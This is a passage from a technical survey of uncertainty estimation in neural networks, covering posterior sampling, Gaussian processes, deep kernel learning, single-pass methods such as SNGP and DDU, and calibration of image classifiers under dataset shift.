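Recent work has made sampling from the posterior much faster. Sommer and Rügamer report that sampling from a good starting point now takes about as long as ordinary training, when it used to take 10 or 100 times as long. The newer methods first train an ensemble and then start one sampling run from each member, so no run has to cross between basins. Many use small batches of data. They also tend to omit the acceptance test in step 3 of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, because in high dimensions the test rejects so many proposals that it causes larger errors than it prevents.

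The table shows the negative log-likelihood in the three image comparisons that Sommer and Rügamer collected. The baseline for the largest network is a single network with weights averaged over training.

| Network | Weights | Data | Baseline | Baseline loss | Loss with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Vision transformer | 22 million | Imagenette | Deep ensemble | 0.99 | 0.77 |
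| Wide convolutional network | 73 million | CIFAR-10 | Averaged weights | 0.56 | 0.31 |

In the first two comparisons, accuracy hardly changed and the gain was mainly in the quality of the probabilities. Both comparisons come from Sommer's own earlier work with colleagues, and the position paper argues openly for sampling. The results are from standard image datasets, so they provide little evidence about performance under shift.

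In earlier experiments, predictions improved when researchers artificially narrowed the posterior, which suggested that the prior or the model was wrong. Sommer and Rügamer attribute much of this "cold posterior effect" to the choice of likelihood and to interactions with data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of images. They also concede that nobody can guarantee that a sampler for a large network has converged, so sampling is also an approximation.

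Prediction is now the main computational burden. Each stored sample is a complete network, and Sommer and Rügamer estimate that a prediction can take up to 1,000 times as long as with a single network, even when ten processor cores share the work. They recommend storing most of the samples and then compressing them into a smaller set that gives similar predictions. For very large models, they suggest fixing most of the pretrained weights and sampling only the rest.

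## Gaussian processes and networks that measure distance from the data

A Bayesian neural network is uncertain about an input only if its sampled networks disagree about it, and each extra sample slows prediction. A Gaussian process (GP) uses one formula to average over infinitely many functions. With a suitable kernel, its uncertainty also grows with distance from the training inputs.

### Predicting with a Gaussian process

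A GP is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Developers usually set its mean to zero and choose a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2) when its variance and length scale are both 1. The correlation between function values is then 0.61 for inputs a distance of 1 apart and 0.01 for inputs a distance of 3 apart.

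Suppose the N training labels y are function values plus normal noise with variance s². Let K be the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and k* the vector of kernel values between a new input x* and the training inputs. The posterior for the function's value at x* is normal, with

mean = k*ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y

variance = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k*

The mean is a weighted sum of the training labels. The variance is the prior variance minus a term that depends on where the training inputs lie, but not on their labels.

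With a single observation, y = 1 at x = 0, and a noise variance of 0.01, the mean is exp(−x²/2)/1.01 and the variance is 1 − exp(−x²)/1.01.

| x | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.9999 |

At x = 3, the GP has almost returned to its prior. In a two-class problem the function serves as the logit, so a mean near zero gives each class a probability near one half. (The posterior is then no longer exactly normal, and developers approximate it, for instance with a Laplace approximation.)

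This behaviour comes from the RBF kernel. The linear kernel k(x, x′) = xx′ describes straight lines through the origin with a random slope. After an observation of y = 1 at x = 1, the mean is 0.99x and the standard deviation is about 0.1x, so the mean is about ten standard deviations from zero at every distance. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) point out in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* that a GP with a linear kernel on a network's features is equivalent to Bayesian inference over its last layer. That is why the averaged confidence in the previous section levelled off.

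### Variance that grows with the cube of the distance

Because a ReLU network has finitely many units, the variance of its logit eventually grows only with the square of the distance. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, add an endless supply of units. Put a unit max(0, x − c) at closely spaced values of c from zero upwards, and give each one an independent random weight with variance σ² times the spacing. As the spacing shrinks, the variance of their sum at x becomes

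σ² ∫ (x − c)² dc = σ²x³/3

where the integral runs from 0 to x. A mirrored set of units covers negative x. Nobody has to train these units, because a GP with the corresponding kernel, the cubic spline kernel, already includes all of them.

Kristiadi and colleagues add this GP to the logits of a trained Bayesian neural network. Its variance is close to zero near the origin, where developers centre the training data, so predictions there hardly change. The table continues the example of the one-unit network, whose slope had a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, and adds a variance of 0.01x³.

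| Distance x | Fixed network | Averaged network | Averaged network plus GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.99995 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The mean logit grows like x and its standard deviation like x^1.5, so the scaled logit shrinks like 1/√x and the confidence approaches one half. With C classes, the confidence approaches 1/C. The proof treats the network as linear in its weights and uses a multi-class version of the averaging formula.

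The decline is slow, as the table shows. To give the kernel more effect close to the data, Kristiadi and colleagues also apply it to the features in each hidden layer. An image with ordinary pixel values may have features far from those of the training images. The next table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that each method accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images.

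| Method | Digits | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | 28.2 | 38.9 | 17.8 | 72.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 23.0 | 51.0 | 11.3 | 74.7 |
| Laplace, last layer | 24.8 | 29.8 | 15.7 | 69.5 |
| Laplace plus GP, tuned on familiar images | 3.9 | 29.6 | 13.8 | 65.8 |
| Laplace plus GP, tuned with noise images too | 3.6 | 24.2 | 9.6 | 63.0 |

The improvement is large for digits and modest elsewhere. Tuning with noise images improved detection but slightly worsened calibration on familiar data. Kristiadi and colleagues expected a trade-off like this, because a single variance setting per layer cannot be both high for outliers and low for nearby training images.

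### The cost of an exact GP, and distances between images

One reason not to use a GP with an RBF kernel for the whole problem is the amount of computation. Inverting the N × N matrix takes a number of operations proportional to N³, which is about 10¹⁴ for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Developers can instead summarise the data with M inducing points, whose locations and values they learn during training. The number of operations then grows roughly as NM², which for CIFAR-10 with 1,000 inducing points is 2,500 times smaller.

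A more serious problem is that distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of how similar two images are. In a black image 32 pixels high with a white vertical line one pixel wide, moving the line sideways by one pixel changes 64 pixels, so the distance between the two images is √64 = 8. The distance from the original to an entirely black image is only √32 = 5.7. An RBF kernel on pixels therefore assigns the original a higher similarity to the black image than to the image with the shifted line.

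### Deep kernel learning

Deep kernel learning passes each input through a network g and applies the kernel to the features, k(g(x), g(x′)). The weights of g become parameters of the kernel. Developers can train them together with the rest of the GP by maximising the log marginal likelihood, which is the log probability of the training labels averaged over all functions in the prior:

log p(y) = −½ log|K + s²I| − ½ yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y + constant

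The first term is a complexity penalty, which is smaller when the kernel makes the training points more correlated, and the second term rewards a good fit. Early papers on the method predicted that the complexity penalty would prevent overfitting.

Ober and colleagues found that a Gaussian process with a deep kernel can overfit more than the same network trained on squared error. On a one-dimensional problem with 200 points, it gave a jagged curve that extrapolated wildly, while an ordinary Gaussian process gave a smooth one. The deep kernel had learned correlations close to 1 between points across the whole range.

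They explain this with a short calculation. Most kernels include an adjustable overall variance a. If the noise scales with a, the objective depends on a through −(N/2) log a − A/(2a), where A measures the misfit at a = 1. At the best value, a = A/N, the fit term equals −N/2 for every kernel. Kernels then differ only in their complexity penalty, which a flexible network can lower by correlating all the data points.

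Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, object that *a* also appears in the complexity penalty and that its best value depends on the labels. Two noise-free observations with correlation ρ are enough to check this, since the objective is then −log *a* − ½ log(1 − ρ²), leaving out constants.

| Labels | Correlation ρ | Best a | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
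| 1 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 1 and 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 2.31 |
| 1 and −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.99 | 100 | −2.65 |

The objective favours high correlation between points with similar labels and penalises it between points with opposite labels, so the fit still matters, as Wilson and colleagues claim. This corrects Ober and colleagues' explanation but does not invalidate their experiments. Wilson and colleagues, who introduced deep kernel learning under that name in 2016, agree that the marginal likelihood can be a poor guide to performance on new data and that the method needs careful training. *Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (2022) also supports Ober and colleagues' practical point that a deep kernel can overfit a small dataset while its complexity penalty looks low.

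In experiments on CIFAR-10, Ober and colleagues started with an ordinary trained network, then either trained it further, fitted a GP to its fixed features, or trained the GP and network together. Accuracy was 78% to 79% in every case. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on test images (lower is better).

| Method | Batches of 100 images | Batches of 500 images |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained further | 2.30 | 2.88 |
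| GP on fixed features | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| GP and network trained together | 1.13 | 1.45 |

Joint training had no real advantage, and with larger batches it was clearly worse, even though it reached a higher value of its training objective. Ober and colleagues conclude that the randomness of small batches, rather than the marginal likelihood, protects deep kernels from overfitting. Averaging over the network's weights as well as the GP removed the jagged fit on the small problem, but it brings back the extra computation needed for sampling.

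### Feature collapse

A learned feature map can also discard the differences between unfamiliar inputs and familiar ones, so that it maps both to the same features. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) calls this feature collapse.

In the cows and camels example, let one feature be 1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a camel's, and another be 1 for grass and −1 for sand. The training set has one cow on grass, with label 1, and one camel on sand, with label −1. For a cow on sand, a GP with the RBF kernel above has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.96, so its prediction is uncertain, as it should be. Suppose instead that the network keeps only the background feature, which is enough to fit the training data. The cow on sand then has the same features as the training camel, so the GP confidently predicts a camel, with a mean of −0.99 and a variance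 of 0.01.

The usual protection is to make the feature map h bi-Lipschitz, which means that

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

for some positive constants L₁ and L₂. The lower bound keeps different inputs apart. The upper bound stops tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

### Spectral-normalised neural Gaussian processes

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) starts from what a classifier should output if nothing is known about unfamiliar inputs and their true labels may be the worst possible. The best output is a weighted average of the trained classifier's prediction and equal probabilities for all classes, with the prediction weighted by the probability that the input is familiar. With ten classes, a trained confidence of 0.95 and a 60% chance of familiarity,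 the confidence should be 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.61. This rule is cautious, and under a mild covariate shift the equal probabilities may discard learned knowledge that still applies.

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) approximates this behaviour with one network. It relies on residual blocks, which output their input x plus a learned change g(x). If g multiplies distances by at most α, where α < 1, then by the triangle inequality the distance between two outputs is between (1 − α) and (1 + α) times the distance between their inputs.

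1. Update the network's weights on a small batch in the ordinary way.
2. Estimate the largest singular value of each hidden weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. If it exceeds a chosen limit c, multiply the matrix by c divided by that value. This is spectral normalisation. A matrix with a largest singular value of 2 and a limit of 0.9 shrinks by a factor of 0.45.
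3. Turn the hidden features h into D random features Φ = √(2/D) cos(Wh + b). The entries of W are random draws from N(0, 1), those of b are uniform between 0 and 2π, and both stay fixed. The logit of class k is Φ·β_k, and training learns β_k along with the hidden layers.
4. In the last pass through the data, compute the matrix I + Σ p_ik(1 − p_ik)Φ_iΦ_iᵀ for each class, where p_ik is the predicted probability of class k for training example i. Its inverse Σ_k is a Laplace approximation to the covariance of β_k.
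5. For a new input, compute the logits Φ·β_k and their variances ΦᵀΣ_kΦ. Sample logits from these normal distributions and average the softmax outputs. The hidden layers run only once.

The cosines in step 3 approximate the RBF kernel. The average of 2 cos(w·h + b) cos(w·h′ + b) over b is cos(w·(h − h′)), and averaging that over w gives exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2). Liu and colleagues used 1,024 random features, so each covariance matrix has about a million entries, compared with 2.5 billion for an exact GP on 50,000 images.

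The guarantee from spectral normalisation is loose. With ten blocks and α = 0.5, the distance between two inputs could shrink by a factor of 1,000 or grow by a factor of 58. Developers also tune the limit, c, because other parts of the network rescale the layers. If c is above 1, there is no lower bound on the distance.

Liu and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to compare SNGP with other methods, including versions of SNGP with only one of its two components. They measured accuracy and ECE on corrupted test images. They also used a precision-recall score, with a maximum of 1, to measure how well each method separated CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers.

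| Method | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted | House-number detection | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | 72.9% | 0.153 | 0.781 | 3.9 ms |
| Ten-network ensemble | 77.9% | 0.087 | 0.964 | 38.1 ms |
| Spectral normalisation only | 72.5% | 0.178 | 0.974 | 5.2 ms |
| GP layer only | 71.7% | 0.175 | 0.976 | 5.6 ms |
| SNGP | 74.6% | 0.090 | 0.990 | 6.3 ms |

Each component alone gave worse calibration than the fixed network, but together they nearly matched the ensemble in a sixth of the time. The ensemble was still more accurate. On CIFAR-100 under corruption, SNGP's ECE was 0.117, lower than the ensemble's 0.138.

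SNGP also worked on language. Liu and colleagues trained BERT to recognise requests for 150 services and tested whether it could detect requests for anything else. Given one supported and one unsupported request, both chosen at random, SNGP assigned the unsupported request higher uncertainty 96.9% of the time, compared with 89.7% for the fixed network.

### DUQ, DUE and DDU

Three related methods also need only one pass through a network. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), replaces softmax with a centroid e_c for each class, a running average of that class's features. It scores class c by

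K_c = exp(−‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

where W_c is a learned matrix and n the length of the centroid. The predicted class has the highest K_c, and, as *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) describes it, the uncertainty is one minus that value. To prevent feature collapse, a penalty keeps the gradient of the summed scores with respect to the input close to length 1.

Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE) is a form of deep kernel learning with inducing points and a spectrally normalised network. *On Feature Collapse* reports that DUE needs no pretraining and beat all other single-pass methods at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from photos of house numbers.

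Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues ask whether the special output layers are necessary in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual blocks and spectral normalisation, then fits one normal distribution per class to the features of the training images. A low total density at a new image's features signals epistemic uncertainty, and the softmax output cannot be relied on there. When the density is high, the entropy of the softmax output measures aleatoric uncertainty.

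| Method | Output layer | Protection against collapse | Sign of an unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | Distances to class centroids | Gradient penalty | No centroid is close |
| SNGP | GP with random features | Spectral normalisation | Score from the predicted logits |
| DUE | GP with inducing points | Spectral normalisation | High entropy of the prediction |
| DDU | Softmax | Spectral normalisation | Low density of the features |

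DUQ cannot distinguish an ambiguous image from an unfamiliar one. Suppose σ = 0.1 and the features of a blurred digit lie halfway between the centroids for 4 and 9, at a root-mean-square distance of 0.3 from each. Both scores are exp(−4.5) ≈ 0.01, which is also the highest score for a shoe whose features lie 0.3 from the nearest centroid.

Mukhoti and colleagues tested DDU in active learning, in which a method chooses the examples that people should label next. The pool held 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. DDU chose digits with low feature density and reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled examples. A network that chose by softmax entropy never got far above 50%, because ambiguous digits have high entropy but add little to its training.

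The comparison of methods for detecting unfamiliar images used one type of network. Each figure is the percentage of random pairs, one familiar image and one unfamiliar, in which the unfamiliar image got the higher uncertainty. The ensemble has five members, and its uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction.

| Method | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against house numbers |
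|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.4 | 89.4 | 77.4 |
| DUQ | 93.7 | 85.9 | Did not converge |
| SNGP | 94.0 | 91.1 | 85.7 |
| DDU | 97.9 | 91.3 | 87.5 |
| Ensemble | 97.7 | 92.1 | 79.5 |

SNGP did no better here than an ordinary network at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a large gain. The two papers use different scores, but the ordinary network was also unusually weak in Liu and colleagues' comparison, where spectral normalisation alone raised its score from 0.781 to 0.974.

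DDU's performance depends on the architecture. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, it ranked 71% of pairs correctly, compared with 62% for the best score from a three-network ensemble. With VGG-16, which has no residual connections, DDU ranked only 54% correctly and the ensemble 61%.

DUQ has been hard to train on problems with many classes. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) scaled it to larger problems by replacing the gradient penalty with spectral normalisation, although DDU trained more stably. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces the penalty with a network that satisfies both Lipschitz bounds by construction.

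### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

An unfamiliar image can still be easy to classify. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, therefore tested whether these methods assign higher uncertainty to wrong predictions than to right ones under shift. They call this calibration, but it concerns only how predictions are ranked, so a method could do well on it and still have a high ECE. Most of the methods do not output the probabilities needed to compute an ECE.

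The table gives the percentage of random pairs, each with one wrong and one right prediction, in which the wrong prediction had the higher uncertainty. Random guessing would score 50. The street and driving columns are for semantic segmentation, where the network labels every pixel. The driving scenes come from a simulator. Training used midday scenes, and the tests extended to dusk and rain.

| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Corrupted street scenes | Driving, changed light and weather |
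|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 78.2 | 76.2 | 81.5 | 85.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.6 | 81.8 | 84.6 | 84.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 85.0 | 82.4 | 83.5 | 86.3 |
| SNGP | 83.3 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 85.3 |
| DUQ | 77.3 | Did not converge | Did not converge | Not tested |
| DDU | 67.3 | 63.5 | 73.1 | 46.7 |

DDU, the best single-pass detector of unfamiliar images in the previous table, was the worst at ranking errors, and on the driving scenes it was worse than guessing. SNGP was practically equal to softmax entropy on those scenes, although Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently outperformed it.

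Postels and colleagues attribute DDU's poor results to features that carry a lot of information unrelated to whether a prediction is right. For example, a road's features may look unusual at dusk even where the network still labels the road correctly. SNGP has an advantage because its uncertainty comes from the prediction itself. In the averaging formula of the previous section, the mean logit m reflects distance from the decision boundary, and the variance v reflects distance from the data. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a later paper on SNGP, argues that the two distances are equally important and that SNGP's prediction combines them.

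In DDU's defence, Postels and colleagues scored its density alone, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues intend users to check the softmax entropy as well. They also report that DDU beat ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout in semantic segmentation, on measures that include how often confident predictions are right. But they tested on ordinary validation images, so their results don't resolve the objection about shift. I would use feature density to detect unfamiliar inputs, but I wouldn't rely on it to find a network's mistakes.

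Postels and colleagues also varied the strength of the protection against feature collapse and tested on rotated digits. For DUQ, SNGP and DDU, stronger protection did not reliably give better uncertainty estimates. They suspect the bounds preserve the wrong distance, because spectral normalisation uses Euclidean distance, which means little for images. Liu and colleagues argue that the bounds together lead a network to preserve meaningful differences, but their proof holds for whatever distance the layers use. When the inputs are pixels, that distance has the fault shown by the shifted white line.

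### Use in 2025 and 2026

These methods remain in use mainly where predictions must be fast. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* recommends single-pass methods when latency is critical, but repeats the warning that their reliability depends on architecture and training. It adds that, unlike an ensemble, they cannot represent several very different explanations of the data. The software library *probly* (2026) includes both DDU and DUQ, and keeps DUQ's gradient penalty.

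Deep kernel learning has spread further into science, where datasets are often small and each new label is expensive. Wilson and colleagues list applications in materials science, computational chemistry, healthcare and the design of biological sequences. They no longer recommend a single way to train it. Depending on the problem, developers may train the network and GP together, or freeze a pretrained network and fit a GP to its features.

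## Comparisons of confidence and accuracy under measured shift

Averaging over networks and measuring an input's distance from the training data should both lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Testing these methods requires shifted inputs that still have correct answers. Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of this kind in 2019. Later studies have tested newer networks and more natural shifts, and some of their results disagree with the 2019 findings.

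### Corrupted images and advertisements

Besides their digit classifiers, Ovadia and colleagues trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet. They distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blur and pixelation, at five strengths each. They also trained a network on 37 million examples from the advertising company Criteo to predict whether people would click on an ad. To simulate categories that appear and disappear over time, they randomly replaced values of the categorical features, using a higher probability of replacement for a stronger shift.

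The table gives the median ECE across the shifted test sets and, for images, the upper quartile. The ensemble has ten members.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Advertisements, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 |
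| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.100 |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.127 |

On the median CIFAR-10 set, temperature scaling removed more than half of the single network's calibration error, leaving it close to the ensemble's. Under stronger corruption, the scaled network's error was much higher than the ensemble's. Temperature scaling applies the same temperature at every level of corruption, whereas the members of an ensemble can disagree more as the images get worse.

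On the advertisements, temperature scaling worsened the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113 and the median NLL from 0.79 to 0.83. This may be because the network was slightly underconfident on familiar data. The best temperature there would then be below 1, which raises confidence on every input, including shifted ones where it is already too high. The ensemble's ECE was no better than the single network's, but its median NLL was only 0.55, which suggests that it made fewer extremely confident mistakes.

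Varying only the last layer achieved little. On CIFAR-10, both last-layer methods were about as poorly calibrated as the single network, and replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process with 100 inducing points per class did no better. In each of these methods, all the plausible last layers share one set of features, so if a corrupted photograph of a cat has the features of a dog, they will all classify it as a dog. The comparison predates SNGP and similar methods. Ovadia and colleagues write that the last-layer methods did worse than the single network on shifted images, but this is not true of last-layer dropout in their own ImageNet figures, where it matched temperature scaling.

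Variational inference over the whole network had the lowest test accuracy on digits, but by far the best Brier score once the shift was large. It was not as successful on larger problems. Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to get working on ImageNet, and its ECE on the advertisements was 0.254.

The appendix lists the CIFAR-10 quartiles of the NLL in reverse order, giving 2.356 as the single network's lower quartile and 0.578 as its upper one. The corrected upper quartiles are 2.356 for the single network, 1.685 for temperature scaling and 1.543 for the ensemble, so the ensemble still has the lowest.

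Ensembles also did best on newsgroup posts and bacterial DNA sequences, but their DNA results were still poor. The networks were trained on ten classes of bacteria and tested on a mix of these and 60 unknown classes, for which no prediction could be correct. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

### Newer architectures

Ovadia and colleagues compared methods while keeping the architecture fixed for each dataset. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) varied the architecture instead. They tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families, with and without temperature scaling, on ImageNet and shifted versions of it. The shifted versions included corrupted images, the ImageNetV2 photographs, artistic depictions of ImageNet classes such as drawings and sculptures, and photographs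 that other researchers had selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that larger and more accurate networks were worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues found no such general trend. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, a network built only from fully connected layers, were both accurate and well calibrated. Their ECE still rose with the severity of image corruption, but more slowly than that of convolutional networks.

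Within most families of networks, the larger ones were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs but better calibrated on strongly corrupted ones. This pattern was clearest after temperature scaling, which removes the average over- or underconfidence on the ordinary photographs.

The two studies also disagree about whether good calibration on familiar data predicts good calibration under shift. Ovadia and colleagues found that it usually did not, while Minderer and colleagues found that the architectures best calibrated on ImageNet were generally also the best calibrated on the shifted sets. Both findings can be right, because temperature scaling, for example, can correct confidence on familiar images without changing what the network has learned, whereas a better architecture may learn features that also suit the shifted images.

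### Networks that start out underconfident

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared older networks, including ResNet and a vision transformer, with ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, which they call current-generation models, although ConvNeXt dates from 2022. The newer networks were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was more accurate than the vision transformer (86.2% compared with 81.8%) but had a higher calibration error (an ECE of 0.094 compared with 0.038).

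On ImageNetV2, the newer networks' ECE was between 0.022 and 0.037 lower than on the original test set, even though they became less accurate. The older networks' ECE was between 0.016 and 0.051 higher. Hekler and colleagues point out that shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, which offsets underconfidence. For example, if a shift lowers accuracy from 86% to 70% and lowers every network's confidence by 8 points, confidence rises by 8 points relative to accuracy.

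| Network | Confidence, familiar data | Gap | Confidence, shifted data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 90% | +4 | 82% | +12 |
| Underconfident | 77% | −9 | 69% | −1 |
| Underconfident, after temperature scaling | 86% | 0 | 78% | +8 |

The underconfident network is almost perfectly calibrated after the shift, although its confidence changed no more than the overconfident network's. It was underconfident before the shift, and its confidence did not fall enough as accuracy dropped, so the two errors happen to cancel. A weaker or stronger shift would leave a larger gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

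The last row shows that recalibration can make calibration worse under shift. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on familiar images from 0.094 to 0.016, but it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest corruption strengths. More flexible recalibration methods had the same problem.

The starting point is only part of the explanation, because Hekler and colleagues also report that confidence rose less, relative to accuracy, in the newer networks than in the older ones. ConvNeXt was still underconfident on photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

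Why are these networks underconfident at all? Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but they list regularisation among the candidates. One common form is label smoothing, which trains the network towards a probability of

(1 − λ) + λ/C

for the right class, where C is the number of classes and λ is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. With 1,000 classes and λ = 0.1, the target is about 0.90. A network that reaches this target on every image has a confidence of 0.90 even if it is always right.

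In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested label smoothing on more realistic shifts. They trained 420 networks on eight tasks. The shifts included new mammography scanners, new staining protocols for tissue samples and wildlife cameras in new places. Some networks started from random weights and others from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained for general use.

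Label smoothing worked best when combined with entropy regularisation, which rewards the network for spreading out its probabilities. Among networks trained from random weights and not recalibrated, this combination had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On two of them, its ECE was half that of ordinary training. After recalibration, no training loss consistently beat the ordinary one.

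A simple change to temperature scaling also improved the calibration of single networks. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, which belong to none of the classes, to the data used to choose the temperature. About one texture image for every ten original images was enough, even for X-rays and mammograms, which look nothing like the textures. The extra images probably help by raising the chosen temperature, which lowers confidence on every image.

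These remedies often worsened calibration on familiar data, as one would expect if they lower confidence on all inputs. A developer who expects a shift may reasonably accept that. But if a network reports low confidence for every patient, a doctor can't use that confidence to identify the unusual ones.

### Unseen subtypes of known classes

Many real shifts, unlike corruption, do not make an image look wrong. For example, a wildlife classifier may be shown a species that was missing from its training data but belongs to a group it was trained to recognise. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained networks to recognise broad categories, such as "dog" or "fungus", from some of their subtypes and tested them on others. The correct label for an unseen kind of fungus is still "fungus", so this is covariate shift in the narrow sense, but the training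 data contain no examples of the unseen subtypes to reweight.

The table gives the results for ResNet-50 networks trained from random weights. The first three datasets come from ImageNet and its larger parent collection. In the last dataset, the categories are biological orders and the subtypes are species.

| Dataset | Accuracy, seen | Accuracy, unseen | Confidence, seen | Confidence, unseen | ECE, seen | ECE, unseen |
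|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 broad categories | 91.0% | 60.7% | 93.4% | 82.3% | 0.025 | 0.217 |
| 17 categories of living things | 89.2% | 56.8% | 93.4% | 84.4% | 0.045 | 0.276 |
| 26 categories of objects | 84.0% | 45.3% | 88.1% | 71.8% | 0.044 | 0.265 |
| 25 biological orders | 76.2% | 63.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% | 0.103 | 0.193 |

Accuracy fell by 13 to 39 points, while confidence fell by only 4 to 16. The other four architectures, including a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt, showed the same pattern.

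Su and colleagues then tested whether any equal loss of accuracy would have had this effect by corrupting images of seen subtypes until accuracy fell as far as it had on the unseen ones. Averaged over the four datasets, confidence fell by 17.3 points on the corrupted images and 9.9 points on the unseen subtypes, while accuracy fell by about 28 points on both. The networks became overconfident in both cases, but more so on the unseen subtypes, whose images looked normal. Tests on corrupted images may therefore underestimate how overconfident a network will be on new subtypes of familiar classes.

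Temperature scaling reduced the ECE on unseen subtypes from 0.217 to 0.178 for the 25 broad categories, and from 0.193 to 0.083 for the biological orders. A temperature fitted to the unseen subtypes would have removed most of the calibration error, but to fit it, a developer would have to know which inputs were unseen.

Distance in feature space did not identify the unseen subtypes. Su and colleagues measured how far each image's features lay from the nearest class centre in the training data. In random pairs of images, one from a seen subtype and one from an unseen subtype, the unseen one was farther away 45% to 47% of the time, slightly less often than by chance. This is another example of feature collapse. Training a network only to label images "dog" does little to separate the breeds' features, so an unseen breed's features end up among those of the others.

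More varied training data reduced the problem. Among the 25 broad categories, those with more training subtypes tended to be less overconfident on new subtypes, with a rank correlation of −0.82. "Dog", with 117 subtypes, stayed well calibrated. To check that variety rather than quantity was responsible, Su and colleagues kept the number of images per category fixed and increased the number of subtypes from one to four. The gap in ECE between seen and unseen subtypes fell from 0.31 to 0.23, which is still large.

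### What pretraining changes

The evidence is mixed on whether pretraining helps in the same way, by exposing a network to more kinds of image. This is partly because the studies compare different things.

Minderer and colleagues compared versions of BiT pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. More data improved accuracy, but for one ResNet-50 version the ECE on ordinary ImageNet images after temperature scaling barely changed, at 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. The networks were fine-tuned on images from that same distribution, so the comparison provides little evidence about calibration under shift.

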